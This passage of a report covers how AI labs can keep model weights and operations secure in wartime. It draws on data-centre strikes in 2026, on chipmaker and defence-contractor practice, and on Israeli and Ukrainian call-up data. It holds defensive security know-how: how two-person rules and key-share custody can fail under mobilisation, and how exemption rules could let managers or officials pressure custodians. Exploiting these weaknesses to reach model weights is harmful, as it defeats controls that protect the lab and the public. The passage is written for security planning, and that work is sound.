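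Iran claimed it hit the Bahrain site because AWS ran US military work there. AWS declined to comment. An Air Force contractor quoted in Tom's Hardware said the US keeps classified government work in facilities on its own soil, but that the strikes might have affected some contractor data. RUSI thinks Iran very probably didn't know whether the buildings it hit were doing military work. The Revolutionary Guard told state media that the attacks were partly meant to find out what role the sites played. That admission is damaging because the Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target before striking it.

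Russia's Defence Ministry justified its strikes by claiming that Ukrainian data centres process and transmit intelligence for the armed forces. Such military use can make a data centre a lawful target, but the claim would have to be true of each building struck, and the ministry's joke about a "digital detox" suggests a broader aim. Kyiv presented its attacks on Yandex as retaliation. The Protocol bans reprisals against civilian objects, so Ukraine would need to show that Yandex's sites contributed to Russian military action.

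How to count the harm is also disputed. RUSI includes lost data and failed services in the civilian harm that an attacker has to weigh. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts did not consider data an "object" in the legal sense. If they are right, the burnt servers count as damage to property, but the files on them may not. An attacker who expects customers to lose years of records could then give that loss little or no weight.

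These arguments matter to a lab because its choice of customers can change its legal position. If an army uses a lab's model to plan operations, the data centre running the model for the army may become a lawful target, along with anything else in the building. An enemy could make that argument about cloud sites in Israel, since AWS and Google have had long-term contracts with the Israeli military. A lab can reduce the danger by serving military customers from separate buildings, far from its researchers and main weights, but it can't do much if its cloud company rents the next hall to an army.

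In 2026 three governments at war attacked commercial data centres, and at least two of them gave a military reason. A lab should therefore plan for the possibility that an enemy will consider its site a target, whatever its lawyers advise.

### What each defence costs and achieves

| Defence | Main cost | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the enemy | Slower service, or staff who have to move | AWS customers recovered in regions outside the war; Yandex's sites around Moscow were not far enough away |
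| Dispersal within the country | Spare machines at every site | Datagroup kept running from backup sites; AWS in Bahrain and Yandex lost too many sites at once |
| Hardening | Much more expensive construction | The UAE is considering underground sites |
| Air defence | Scarce interceptors, mostly under government control | Drones reached data centres in the UAE and Russia |
| Concealment | Little money, constant discipline | Yandex had blurred its sites on its own maps |
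| Backup abroad | A second site to guard, and possible legal trouble | Most AWS customers recovered from backups or other copies |

Air defence could in principle protect everything in the building, including the people. But a lab can't decide where the government puts its interceptors, and a data centre has to compete for them with air bases, power stations and hospitals. RUSI lists the depletion of air-defence stocks among the ways Iran's campaign harms its enemies. The published record leaves out attacks that air defence stopped, so it can't show how often this protection works.

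An owner can choose to harden a data centre but may not be able to afford it. Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves as heat. The Kaluga site was designed to draw 63 megawatts, and even if its servers were in a bunker, that heat would have to reach the surface through cooling equipment that a drone could hit. The power lines would also be exposed, so a bunker might save the disks without keeping the service running. A lab that only wants to save the disks can put an encrypted drive in an ordinary safe deep underground for a tiny fraction of the price.

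Concealing a data centre costs little, but Yandex's experience shows how easily it fails. The independent outlet Verstka found that Yandex Maps blurred the satellite images of four of the company's cloud data centres, including Sasovo and Kaluga. The Insider found that Yandex's own website had described the Kaluga project, that the city administration had published documents about it, and that the electricity grid operator had announced its connection. A new building that draws 49 megawatts is difficult to keep secret from suppliers, officials and neighbours. The secret zones that Yandex has opened since may stay secret longer if they are small or in existing buildings.

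Dispersing sites within one country can protect against a few strikes but not a campaign. Placing them farther from the conflict works better, but drones and missiles keep gaining range, so a site that is safe today may not be in ten years.

A backup abroad is by far the best-value protection for weights. The main expense is guarding the second site and its keys. Ukraine's evacuation of state and bank data in 2022 remains the strongest example. Estonia also keeps copies of state records on servers abroad, in a "data embassy". RUSI sees both cases as evidence against the idea that a country's data is safest at home. But it warns that relying on US technology companies for backups could be risky if attackers single out those companies.

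The largest obstacle to keeping copies abroad may be legal. Some countries require certain data to stay within their borders. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, a company can obey and risk losing its only copy to a missile, or keep a copy abroad and risk a heavy fine. A lab that trains on such data, or whose government treats its weights as a controlled technology, could face the same choice.

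## How chipmakers and defence contractors have kept sites running in wartime

Israeli chipmakers and arms manufacturers have worked through rocket, missile and drone attacks since October 2023. Those listed in the US must describe their main risks to investors every year, so outsiders know more about how they coped than about how any AI lab has. They kept working partly by moving people and light equipment, holding larger inventories, and preparing other factories in advance. An AI lab can use some of these methods, and has the advantage that it can copy its weights in minutes, while a chip factory takes years to duplicate.

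### What a filing reveals

Two of the fullest accounts are the annual reports for 2025 (*Form 20-F*) that Tower Semiconductor and Elbit Systems filed with the US securities regulator. Tower makes chips to other companies' designs, and its Israeli factory is in Migdal Haemek, less than 50 kilometres from Lebanon. Elbit, based in Haifa, makes drones, munitions and military electronics.

Investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important, so a company's statement that a disruption has already happened is fairly strong evidence that it did. A warning that something "could" happen is much weaker evidence, because lawyers add such warnings for almost any problem. Both companies also have a reason to sound calm, since bad news can lower their share price.

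Small losses may not appear in company disclosures. Companies must disclose what is material, meaning important enough to affect an investor's decision. Accountants often start from a threshold of 5% of pre-tax profit, although smaller items can matter for other reasons. Elbit earned $562 million before tax in 2025, so 5% would be about $28 million. A strike that cost $20 million and closed a workshop for a month might therefore go unmentioned.

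In their accounts of the war, neither company says how many working days any plant lost or reports a missile hit on one. Elbit found no material loss of value in its long-term assets, which include its buildings and equipment, in 2023, 2024 or 2025. It is therefore unlikely that a major plant was destroyed, but smaller hits are possible.

### Working under fire

Rockets from Gaza and Lebanon landed in areas where Elbit had plants and staff. The company temporarily evacuated people from exposed sites and moved some production lines to other buildings. It also built up stocks of raw materials and components, hired more people and added shifts at some plants. Elbit warns that a higher volume of work makes accidents more likely.

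Elbit could move some production lines fairly easily because some of its products are made largely by assembling and testing parts that it buys. A lorry can carry the workbenches and test equipment to another hall, where production can restart.

Elbit Systems' revenue grew by 16% in 2025, to $7.9 billion. The company's *20-F for 2025* puts revenue for the first quarter of 2026, which included a month of war with Iran, at $2.19 billion. MarketBeat's *Elbit Systems Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives $2.15 billion for the previous quarter.

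These figures are weaker evidence of uninterrupted production than they look. Elbit books most of its revenue in proportion to what it has spent on a contract, so revenue can keep rising while deliveries slip. The company acknowledges that staff absences for reserve duty have delayed some of its programmes. The war also brought many new orders from the Israeli defence ministry.

A chip factory can't be moved by lorry. Tower's machines are sensitive to vibrations from even minor earthquakes. A very short power cut can ruin the wafers (the silicon discs that become chips) in production, and resetting the equipment can take a long time. A missile could therefore stop production without hitting the factory, by shaking the ground or cutting a power cable.

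Interruptions to chipmaking can be expensive. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, recorded a loss of about NT$5.3 billion (about $170 million) after insurance in early 2025, following several earthquakes in Taiwan. Interruptions do much less damage to an AI training run. If a lab saves its model every hour, it loses at most an hour of computation in a power cut, plus the time needed to restart, whereas a chipmaker may lose weeks of work on a ruined wafer.

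Damage to another company's equipment can disrupt a site as much as damage to its own. On 19 March 2026 an Iranian missile hit electrical equipment at Israel's largest oil refinery, in Haifa. The owner said that most of the production units kept working, but that equipment belonging to another company went offline and could take "a few days" to restart (S&P Global, *Israel's Haifa refinery confirms damage to 'essential' infrastructure*, 2026). The owner made this forecast one day after the strike, so it may have been optimistic. A lab that rents space in a data centre depends on other companies for power, cooling water and network connections, and should find out how long each would take to repair.

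Tower's clearest wartime problem came from disrupted travel rather than damage. After the conflict with Iran began in February 2026, foreign technicians could not reach Israel to install new machines at the company's factory there. This may delay part of a $920 million expansion at plants in Israel, the United States and Japan. Tower warns that the same problem could prevent repairs to machines already in use.

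Data centres also rely on specialists from the companies that supply their chips and cooling systems. Suppose a lab has 10,000 AI chips in servers of eight, and 5% of the chips fail each year (an invented rate). After six months without outside technicians, about 250 chips will have failed. If each failure puts a whole server out of use, the lab loses nearly a fifth of its computing power. If its own staff can move working chips from one broken server to another, it loses less than 3%. Moving chips is difficult in some servers, but training a few local technicians would clearly help a lot.

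### Preparing a second place to work

Tower lists "multi-site qualification of certain process flows" among its precautions. A process flow is the long series of steps that turns a blank wafer into chips. To qualify it at a second factory, engineers install the right machines, make test wafers and adjust the process until the chips perform as they should. Customers may also have to reapprove their products.

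Tower has factories in Israel, California and Texas that make silicon photonics, chips that carry data as light and are in demand for AI data centres. Losing the Israeli factory would reduce production but not necessarily end it. This precaution covers only "certain" processes, though, and the other factories would need spare capacity to take on its work.

Commercial pressure can discourage this kind of dispersal. In 2025 Tower closed the older of its two factories in Migdal Haemek and moved some of the work into the newer one to make production more efficient. Both were in the same town, so Tower probably lost little protection against a war, but it did lose some against a fire or a single missile.

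TSMC is trying something similar on a larger scale. It has opened factories in Arizona and in Kumamoto, Japan, and is building one in Dresden. It says it is expanding because customers want some geographical flexibility and because of government support. The United States has agreed to provide up to $6.6 billion in direct funding, and Germany up to €5 billion.

These factories would only partly replace the ones in Taiwan. Chipmakers label each generation of their technology in nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. The first Arizona factory makes 4-nanometre chips. TSMC expects the second, designed for 3-nanometre and newer chips, to reach high-volume production in the second half of 2027, almost five years after 3-nanometre production began in Taiwan. The company began mass-producing 2-nanometre chips in late 2025 and is preparing factories for them in two Taiwanese cities.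 Its global research centre is also in Taiwan.

| What the company wanted in a second place | How long it took |
|---|---|
| Tower's chip processes, in a shared factory in Italy | About three years, from the agreement in 2021 to full qualification in 2024 |
| TSMC's 3-nanometre production, in Arizona | Due almost five years after Taiwan |
| Elbit's production lines from evacuated areas | Moved during the war; Elbit gives no times |
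| A two-terabyte model, over a 10-gigabit connection | Less than half an hour |

A lab that sends a copy of its weights abroad every two weeks has a far more up-to-date backup than TSMC has in Arizona. But replacing the lab's computing power is more like replacing a factory. Tower warns that new machines can take 12 to 18 months to arrive when demand is high, and a lab that has lost thousands of AI chips could wait about as long.

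TSMC has published little about what it would do if China attacked. It lists geopolitical tension, sabotage and terrorism among the threats it faces, along with natural hazards such as sandstorms and volcanic eruptions. In a crisis, its chairman would lead a command centre of senior executives, and the company runs drills. In discussing disasters, it describes practical steps against earthquakes and drought, such as anchoring machines and recycling water, but nothing as specific for a blockade or a missile attack. It may well have such plans but keep them secret because they would help an attacker.

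Spreading work across several sites gives less protection when each site does different work. Intel splits its research in Israel among several cities. It lists processors and AI in Haifa, communications and AI in Petah Tikva, and work including software and cybersecurity in Jerusalem. If one site closed, the others could stay open but might not be able to do its work. If three sites each have a 10% chance of closing during a war, the risks are independent, and no site can replace another, there is a 27% chance that at least one speciality stops. A lab that puts its data team in one city and its training team in another has the same problem, unless some people in each city can do both jobs.

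### New investment is easier to move than an old factory

Intel's main chip factory in Israel is in Kiryat Gat, less than 30 kilometres from Gaza, and employs more than 4,000 people, according to CTech. In the first months of the Gaza war, Intel confirmed that it would build a $25 billion factory on the same site, with a $3.2 billion grant from the Israeli government. Intel called the expansion an important part of its efforts to create a "more resilient global supply chain", according to Evertiq's *Intel secures $3.2bn grant for Israeli chip plant*.

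By June 2024 Intel had postponed its $25 billion chip plant in Israel. The Jewish Press (2024) reported that the company had also moved some senior executives from Israel to its new factory in Ohio. Intel attributed its decisions to business conditions, market dynamics and responsible capital management in a statement reported in Industrial Info Resources' *Intel Presses Pause on $25 Billion Chip Plant in Israel*.

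The war may have influenced the decision, but Intel had serious financial problems at the time. In 2025 it also abandoned planned factories in Germany and Poland, which were not under attack. According to TrendForce, Intel's Israeli arm has since said its plans were still under review, and a grant of about $346 million reportedly stayed in Israel's 2026 budget.

Intel's public statements are about investment, so they don't show how much output its existing Kiryat Gat factory lost during the war. A company can't easily move an expensive factory away from a front line, but it can build the next one somewhere safer. A lab can likewise choose a location each time it orders a large group of chips, and it can keep its researchers in a city exposed to conflict while doing the next training run in another country.

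### More sites, more ways to leak

Engineers at each new chip factory need to know the temperatures, chemicals and machine settings used to make the chips, so each factory adds people who could steal that information. TSMC acknowledges that it has faced "increased challenges" in protecting its intellectual property as it has expanded into certain places outside Taiwan, and it does not promise that its precautions will be enough.

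Secrets can also leak through suppliers. In September 2025 a cyberattack on one of Elbit's suppliers exposed unclassified material about an Elbit project, although the attackers did not get into Elbit's network. When suppliers have been attacked, Elbit has sometimes delayed or stopped work with them until they improved their security. A lab could reserve the right to do the same in its contracts with cloud companies, couriers and repair firms. It would need a replacement ready, because suspending the only company that can cool a data centre would also shut down the data centre.

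Moving work abroad can expose a company to different attackers. Protesters and anti-Israel groups have disrupted and vandalised some of Elbit's foreign sites, which created risks for employees and raised costs. An AI company that works with an army could attract similar protests at offices far from the fighting, where a crowd that breaks in might take laptops.

A lab can keep an encrypted backup of its model weights at a second site, and nobody there needs to be able to decrypt it until the lab has to run the model there. Chipmakers lack this option because the staff of a spare factory have to know the manufacturing process.

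### The losses nobody fully covers

Elbit tells investors that some of its insurance policies exclude war and terrorism. Tower has insurance for property damage and business interruption, but warns that it may not be enough. The Israeli government covers the "reinstatement value" of direct damage from war and terrorism, roughly the cost of repairing or replacing what an attack damaged. Tower cannot promise that the government will keep doing so, or that the payments would cover all the damage.

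Even full payment for direct damage would not compensate a factory for customers who left during repairs, and it would suit an AI lab even less. If a strike destroyed a lab's own data centre, the lab might lose $1 billion of machines and the only copy of a training run that had cost $300 million in electricity, salaries and other expenses. A scheme like Israel's might eventually pay for the machines but probably not for the training run, because a destroyed disk costs a few hundred dollars to replace regardless of the data it held. Regular backups abroad would prevent most of the loss from the training run.

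Neither Tower nor Elbit gives a total cost for its wartime precautions in its account of the war. MarketBeat reports that Elbit planned to raise capital spending to about $300 million in 2026 to expand factories in Israel, Europe and the United States. That is less than 4% of its annual revenue, but the money was mainly for increasing production to meet demand, so it is a poor measure of the cost of protection.

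### What governments give defence firms in return

The Israeli defence ministry provided 28% of Elbit's revenue in 2025. A government that needs a company's weapons has a strong reason to defend its factories, give it scarce materials and help it recover after an attack. Defence firms also employ many people with security clearances, which Elbit describes as time-consuming to obtain. A commercial lab would have to do much of this vetting itself, and could not count on missile interceptors to protect its sites.

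Defence contractors can work very closely with the government and military. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) is a state-owned maker of aircraft, missiles and satellites. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Against the Backdrop of the Campaign in Iran* describes a visit by the ministry's director general to IAI's space facility during the campaign. He praised engineers from industry and the ministry for working alongside an intelligence unit and the air force. Such cooperation probably gives a company better warnings and faster help than an ordinary business would get.

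It also makes the company a more attractive target, and often a lawful one. JNS's *IDF strikes key Iranian missile, naval mine production site in Yazd* (2026) reports that Israel's military announced in March 2026 that it had struck what it called Iran's most central plant for naval missiles and mines. The claim comes from the attacker and can't establish how much production Iran lost, but it suggests why an arms maker would want to avoid having a single most important plant.

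Government protection can limit a company's freedom to move operations abroad. The Israeli defence ministry has been preparing since 2021 to designate Elbit a "defence entity", and Elbit understood in early 2026 that talks were in their final stages. Elbit expects the designation orders to require it to keep its headquarters, essential production lines and development capacity in Israel, and to get approval before transferring certain technology or manufacturing equipment. A lab offered similar protection might need permission to keep a copy of its weights abroad, so it should ask before accepting.

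### What carries over to an AI lab

Tower's practice of qualifying a second factory is probably the most useful one for a lab to copy, and it would cost a lab much less than it costs a chipmaker. Twice a year, custodians could rebuild the key, load the foreign copy onto a dozen or so chips and run a few hundred fixed prompts. The answers should match those from the main site, apart from small rounding differences. The test would reveal problems that checking the file would not, such as a missing copy of the program that turns text into numbers for that model, or a software licence that works only on machines at home.

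Evacuating staff, as Elbit did, also suits a research office, where most people need only a desk, a computer and a secure connection. The lab has to prepare these at a second office in advance. If that office has no secure room when the first missiles land, managers will have to either stop sensitive work or let people do it from flats and hotels. Moving early also protects the researchers themselves.

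Larger stocks of spare chips, power supplies and pumps can keep a lab's data centre running while borders are closed. But unlike an arms maker or chip company, a lab can't build up finished products to sell after production stops, because it can't answer questions before users ask them. Its service therefore stops as soon as its machines do, unless another site is ready to take over.

Most labs won't get the extra orders that helped Elbit through the war. A lab that sells to ordinary businesses may lose customers just when it has to pay for a second site, so it should set aside that money in peacetime.

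## How call-ups affect technical staff and the controls that depend on them

Reserve duty delayed some of Elbit's programmes during the war. An AI lab that lost the same share of its engineers would also have a security problem, because some of its controls work only while enough cleared staff are available to carry them out. How much this weakens security depends on how many people the army calls up, how long it keeps them, and whether they leave at the same time.

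### How many Israeli technology workers went

The best count of call-ups among technology staff covers the first months of the Gaza war. According to the Israel Innovation Authority's *The State of High-Tech* (2024), 28,000 technology employees, about 7% of the workforce, were absent on reserve duty in the last quarter of 2023, compared with a few hundred in a normal quarter. By January and February 2024 the number had fallen below 12,000, or about 3%. These figures come from the national statistics bureau, so they are less likely than company surveys to overrepresent the worst-hit firms, which may be the most eager to respond.

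The army called up men and research and development staff at higher rates than other employees. About 60% of the absent employees worked in R&D, so almost one R&D employee in ten was away. Among women in the industry, 1.8% were absent, while the rate for men works out at about 10%. A lab whose custodians are mostly male engineers should therefore expect to lose more than 7% of them.

Some published figures are much higher. In February 2026 the Authority's director, Dror Bin, put call-ups at 15 to 20% of employees, "and sometimes more", in Arab News' *Battered by Gaza war, Israel's tech sector in recovery mode* (2026). He may have been counting everyone who served at some point, which would be compatible with 7% being away on average. CTech's *Israel's tech workforce is shrinking. Should we worry?* claims that about 20% of technology workers were serving in late 2024, which is harder to believe.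 That would be some 80,000 people, and the article gives no source. The claim looks like an accidental reversal of a Finance Ministry finding, reported in CTech's *High-tech workers comprise 20% of IDF reserves*, that 20% of 148,000 reservists in December 2023 worked in technology. That is about 30,000 people, or 7.5% of the industry, which is close to the statistics bureau's figure.

An industry average can hide a crisis at a single firm. Two weeks into the war, the Israel Innovation Authority (2023) surveyed about 500 companies, and 70% said call-ups had affected their operations, including 80% of multinationals. CTech's *Over 70% of Israeli high-tech companies report difficulties* reported that the average firm had lost about 10% of its staff. A year later, the industry association IATI and the RISE Israel Institute surveyed about 80 human-resources managers for *In the Shadow of a Year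 of War* (2024), and 45% of the firms reported that over 10% of their employees, on average, had been called up during the year.

The 2026 war with Iran kept even more people away from work, and not only because of call-ups. The Israel Innovation Authority's *High-Tech Survey Amidst the War* (2026), which surveyed 637 executives between 18 and 23 March, found that about 48% of companies were missing more than a quarter of their workforce because of reserve duty, closed schools and security restrictions combined. Parents at home with small children can still answer the phone and log in, which reservists often can't, but neither can be physically present as the second person in a secure room.

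Cohen's *About a Quarter of Reservists are Not Employed* gives National Insurance figures on how long reservists served between October 2023 and June 2026, a period that includes both wars with Iran. One in five served more than 300 days, close to a third of the period, and another 27% served between 150 and 300. The figures cover all reservists, not just those in technology, and don't separate out the short war of June 2025.

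People rarely serve all those days in one stretch. The chief technology officer of a cybersecurity company told the Israel Innovation Authority in spring 2024 that employees had been "coming and going for six months already" and struggled to settle back in before the next call-up. For a lab, each call-up means another handover and another account to close and later reopen.

### Staff who leave the country

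Reservists usually return to their jobs, but employers have to permanently replace staff who emigrate. The Israel Innovation Authority's *2025 High-Tech Employment* (2025) counted 8,300 technology employees who left on long-term relocation between October 2023 and July 2024, about 2% of the workforce.

The war explains only part of this. Most long-term departures happen in July and August, and the monthly average for those months rose from 610 in 2022 to 867 in 2023, before the war but after the government had announced its judicial reform (Israel Innovation Authority, *The State of High Tech 2026*, 2026). The report gives 944 for summer 2024, but its stated 14% increase and the monthly numbers in its chart both imply 994. Departures probably fell in 2025, though they stayed above the pre-war level. The Authority counts anyone who spends at least nine months of a year abroad and does not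 subtract people who return, so the net loss is smaller.

The industry as a whole could restore its headcount. Ynetnews' *Defense and chip hiring push Israeli tech employment to new record* puts employment at 424,000 in the first quarter of 2026. But a new recruit can't immediately replace a vetted custodian, and a colleague who wants to move abroad may be more useful. In a December 2025 survey by the Authority and the pay consultancy Zviran, 35% of technology companies reported more requests to relocate, and 19% reported that more employees had moved. Reuters' *Israel's tech sector says more staff seek relocation abroad* (2025) reports that 53% of multinationals saw more requests. If one of those employees is a custodian and the lab has a secure office abroad, moving there protects the custodian from sudden call-ups and keeps their knowledge in the lab.

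### What an exemption costs

Ukraine lets organisations with official "critical" status reserve employees, which protects them from mobilisation. The latest major changes are in Resolution No. 692, which took effect on 2 June 2026, according to the American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine's *Critical Importance Status and Employee Reservation*. UNN's *Booking in 2026* lists membership of Diia.City, a special legal and tax regime for technology companies, among the criteria for critical status. Research institutions can apply through Ukraine's Ministry of Education and Science (2026).

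Diia.City companies now also have to pay their staff and contractors an average of at least €1,200 a month. Forvis Mazars' *Changes for critical enterprises* gives the averaging period as each calendar month, while SUP's *New Reservation Rules* gives it as six months. An AI lab would easily meet the requirement either way, but its suppliers might not. From 1 September 2026, most other private companies must pay each reserved employee at least 25,941 hryvnias a month, three times the minimum wage, or 21,617.5 hryvnias in areas of actual or possible fighting. Guards and electricians at a data centre often work for contractors, so a lab may keep all its engineers and still lose the people who run the building.

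South Korea and Taiwan have let some technical graduates do research work in place of ordinary military service, and Russia exempted some IT workers from its 2022 mobilisation. Governments can change these rules quickly in wartime, as Ukraine has done, so a lab has to recheck them before relying on them.

An exemption tied to a job gives the employer power over the employee. A dismissed engineer may be liable to mobilisation the next day. If the company has reserved more people than its quota allows, it must also choose whose reservations to give up, and managers must request the cancellations within 10 working days of noticing the excess. This makes it hard for staff to refuse a manager's request. The two-person rule in the SL5 draft depends on either person being free to refuse. If both custodians rely on the same manager for their exemptions, that manager can probably get both signatures.

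The government has similar power over the company. It planned to review all existing decisions on critical status by 1 September 2026, according to Sud.ua's *Employee Reservations Under Threat*. An official who wanted access to a model would hardly need to threaten anyone, since the lab's managers would know that refusing might hurt the company at the next review. Companies that develop defence technology under contract with the Defence Ministry are even more dependent on the government. EY explains that they can qualify as critical, but that the contract caps how many employees they may reserve. The rules are not evidence that Ukrainian officials have used them to extract favours, but a lab should assume that somebody could.

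A lab can weaken the employer's hold over custodians fairly easily. It can give decisions about reservations to people who don't manage the custodians, write down the criteria in advance, and make sure at least one custodian in every pair doesn't need the exemption. Its only comparable remedy against the state's hold is to keep some custodians in another country.

Ukraine's rules also make it difficult to hide who works at a lab. Employers must check each new hire's military registration document, and rules in force since 27 June 2026 provide for employers and the registration authorities to exchange data electronically, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). SSI's policy of keeping employees' names off social media would not keep them out of such a system, and someone who hacked it might learn where the engineers work.

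### Ten custodians, six of them needed

Suppose a lab has ten custodians and needs two on each of three daily shifts. It needs six in total, so it can't fill every shift if the army calls up five or more. If the army calls up each custodian with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly k of them is C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of ten. Summing over k = 5 to 10 gives the chance of a shortfall, which is about 3% when p is 0.2 and 37% when p is 0.4. At the industry-wide rate of 7%, it is 0.03%.

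Six is an optimistic minimum. Staffing two posts around the clock takes 336 hours a week, so six custodians would each have to work 56 hours even if nobody were ill or on holiday. Keeping to a 42-hour week would take eight people. The chance of having fewer than eight left is 32% when p is 0.2 and 83% when p is 0.4.

These numbers assume independent call-ups, so they are too low if colleagues serve together. Startups often hire through the founders' army friendships, so several custodians may well belong to the same reserve unit. The table assumes that the army calls up either all members of the shared unit or none, and calls up everyone else independently.

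| Custodians in the same unit | Fewer than six left, p = 0.2 | Fewer than six left, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 37% |
| Three | 8.8% | 39% |
| Five | 20% | 41% |

Each custodian's own risk is the same in every row. With five in one unit, a single order to that unit leaves the lab one person short, so the lab's risk is at least as high as the chance of that order. The effect is largest when call-ups are rare. At a rate of 7%, putting five custodians in the same unit raises the lab's risk more than 200-fold, from 0.03% to 7%. A lab that looked only at the national average would miss this risk.

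Call-up risks aren't fully independent even when staff serve in separate units, because a general mobilisation raises p for everybody on the same day, as it did in October 2023.

### When a custodian leaves, and comes back

The call-up surveys count absences and delays but not lost laptops or misused accounts, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a call-up has led to a leak. The argument for the following precautions is therefore based on how the controls work.

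A custodian called up with a few hours' notice may be halfway through moving a saved version of the model, and may be the only person who knows which copy is current. Giving a fellow custodian the password, security token and key share is quick, but if the lab uses three-of-five key splitting, that colleague then holds two of the three shares an attacker needs. Leaving the absent custodian's share unused and relying on the other four is much safer. Every custodian needs a vetted deputy and a written record of unfinished work.

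Labs may also be tempted to bring in outsiders. The head of a medical-device company told the Israel Innovation Authority that it had hired a subcontractor because so many people were unavailable during the war. That may be fine for testing a device, but a newcomer working on a lab's weights needs supervision, and the people who would normally provide it are away.

Accounts that stay open during military service are dangerous because misuse can go unnoticed. The owner won't notice a strange login while on patrol, and the security team may assume that the reservist is catching up on work. Colleagues may also phone the absent custodian for an approval, which technically meets the rule, but the custodian can't see what is on the screen and may have been awake for two days. The lab can prevent both problems by suspending access automatically when a call-up order arrives. As a backup, it can suspend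 access for anyone who hasn't entered the building for, say, three days, since someone called up at midnight may forget to tell the office.

Suspension should cover everything that could give access to the weights, including code repositories and the authenticator app on a private phone. The reservist can keep ordinary email to stay in touch with colleagues, provided it can't be used to reset other passwords.

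Staff who are called up should leave their work devices behind. RAND recommends keeping weights off laptops from SL2 upwards, but a laptop can still hold credentials, notes and months of internal messages. A soldier may lose it in a vehicle or leave it in a tent, and an enemy who finds it will have plenty of time to examine it. The lab can keep a locked box at reception for laptops and tokens, send a courier to collect them from people who leave from home, and remotely wipe any devices it can't collect.

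If the enemy captures a custodian, suspended passwords are useless and one key share out of five reveals nothing about the key. But three custodians who serve together might be captured together, and their shares would be enough to rebuild the key. The lab should therefore never let three custodians serve in the same unit, and it should replace the shares as soon as a custodian goes missing. Shares should also stay in a safe in the building so that nobody carries one into battle. None of this protects what a researcher remembers. Captives may be safest if their captors don't realise who they are, so the lab shouldn't name a captive's employer in a public appeal without first asking the family and the army.

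Researchers who are called up may also reveal confidential methods to their own side. An officer who learns that a new arrival trains AI models may ask for help with the unit's software, and the researcher may gladly explain a method that only a few people at the lab are supposed to know. Other soldiers may hear it too, and some could easily work for a competitor, since a fifth of Israeli reservists in December 2023 worked in technology. A lab can't supervise these conversations, and banning them entirely would be unrealistic when lives are at stake. But it can tell staff beforehand which few methods they must not discuss, and give them someone to call if an officer insists.

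Staff returning from a call-up should regain access in stages, after an in-person conversation, new passwords and a check of any device that was away. Anyone away for much of a year may also have missed a regular vetting check.

Long reserve duty erodes wages and stalls careers, according to a Taub Center study reported in Ganot (2026), *Israeli reservists risk losing up to 20% of their pay*. In an Employment Service survey of 841 reservists, 41% reported losing a job and 75% reported financial harm (Ynetnews, *The cost of war*). People in serious debt are easier to bribe. A lab would be wrong to treat returning soldiers as suspects, but it can make up their lost pay and keep their jobs open, which costs very little compared with a stolen model.

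### Comparing the remedies

The lab in the example could change where its custodians live, how many it has, or how much work it expects them to do.

| Arrangement | Too few left, p = 0.2 | Too few left, p = 0.4 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten custodians, all liable to call-up, three shifts | 3.3% | 37% | None beyond the risk itself |
| Ten, four of them out of the army's reach, three shifts | 0.2% | 4.1% | Needs a second secure site |
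| Fourteen, all liable, three shifts | 0.04% | 5.8% | More people to vet, bribe or threaten |
| Ten, all liable, one shift a day | Under 0.001% | 0.2% | Most work on the weights stops |

Custodians abroad give the best protection in a large mobilisation. They also help against arrest, and they aren't subject to the hold that a call-up exemption creates over staff. But their role is limited to approving operations from their own secure room. They can't escort an electrician into a building in Tel Aviv, so the second row is too optimistic about work that needs two people on site. The lab also has to hire or move them before a war, since a government may stop people of military age from leaving.

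Cross-training makes more custodians available during call-ups. It would also help when staff are ill or when schools close, as they did in March 2026, keeping Israeli parents at home. But fourteen custodians can form 91 pairs, compared with 45 for ten, so there are about twice as many ways for two dishonest people to defeat the two-person rule. A lab can limit this risk by fully training the four extra custodians as deputies but keeping their access switched off until it needs them. Switching it on should require two people's approval.

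Automatic suspension does not relieve the staff shortage, and may make it more obvious because colleagues can no longer borrow an absent custodian's login. It is still the first measure to adopt, since it costs almost nothing and deals with open accounts, missing devices and much of the danger from capture.

If all other measures fail, the lab falls back on a planned halt. It decides in peacetime what it will do with six custodians, with four, with two and with one. With four, it might run two shifts and postpone new software. With two, it might make only emergency repairs and send out the regular backup. With one, nobody touches the weights. A model that is already running can go on answering users until something breaks. Stopping a training run for a few weeks could be expensive, but managers who know the cost beforehand are less likely to waive the two-person rule in a crisis.

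### Choosing custodians by their military duties

Appointing only people whom the army can't call up would be the simplest remedy, but it may be illegal. Israel's Equal Employment Opportunities Law forbids discrimination over reserve duty, including duty that an employer only expects. In the United States, the Uniformed Services Employment and Reemployment Rights Act bars employers from denying someone a job or promotion because they have an obligation to serve. Even where no law mentions military service, the policy could amount to indirect sex discrimination. In late 2023, men in Israeli technology were more than five times as likely as women to be away on reserve duty.

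The objection is also strong on grounds of fairness. Custodians hold some of the most trusted jobs in a lab, and reservists who have already lost pay and promotions would lose access to those jobs too. Ukrainian employers are legally required to check military registration documents and hold the information, but that doesn't permit them to use it when choosing custodians.

A lab can get most of the benefit without asking staff about their military service. It can create custodian posts in two countries and open them to all qualified staff, train a deputy for every custodian, and suspend access during any long absence, including parental leave and illness. Choosing custodians by nationality instead of location would raise the same legal problem.

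Shared units are harder to deal with because the lab has to know about them to spread the risk, but soldiers may not be allowed to say where they serve. The lab could ask all custodians, in confidence, whether they expect to be away at the same time as a colleague. They could answer without naming a unit or giving a reason, and the lab would use the answers only to arrange shifts and key shares, never to refuse someone a post. A local lawyer would still need to approve the question.

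Some legal systems let employers treat people differently when the job truly requires it. A lab relying on this exception would probably have to explain why a milder measure wasn't enough, which would be difficult when placing four custodians abroad cuts the risk from 37% to about 4%.

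## Threats, abduction and killing of technical staff

An enemy may kill or abduct technical staff or frighten them into leaving, whereas engineers called up by an army usually return. In 2025 and 2026, states killed scientists in their homes and told technology workers to abandon their offices, but there is still little evidence that anyone has attacked AI researchers because of their work.

### What Iran threatened and what it hit

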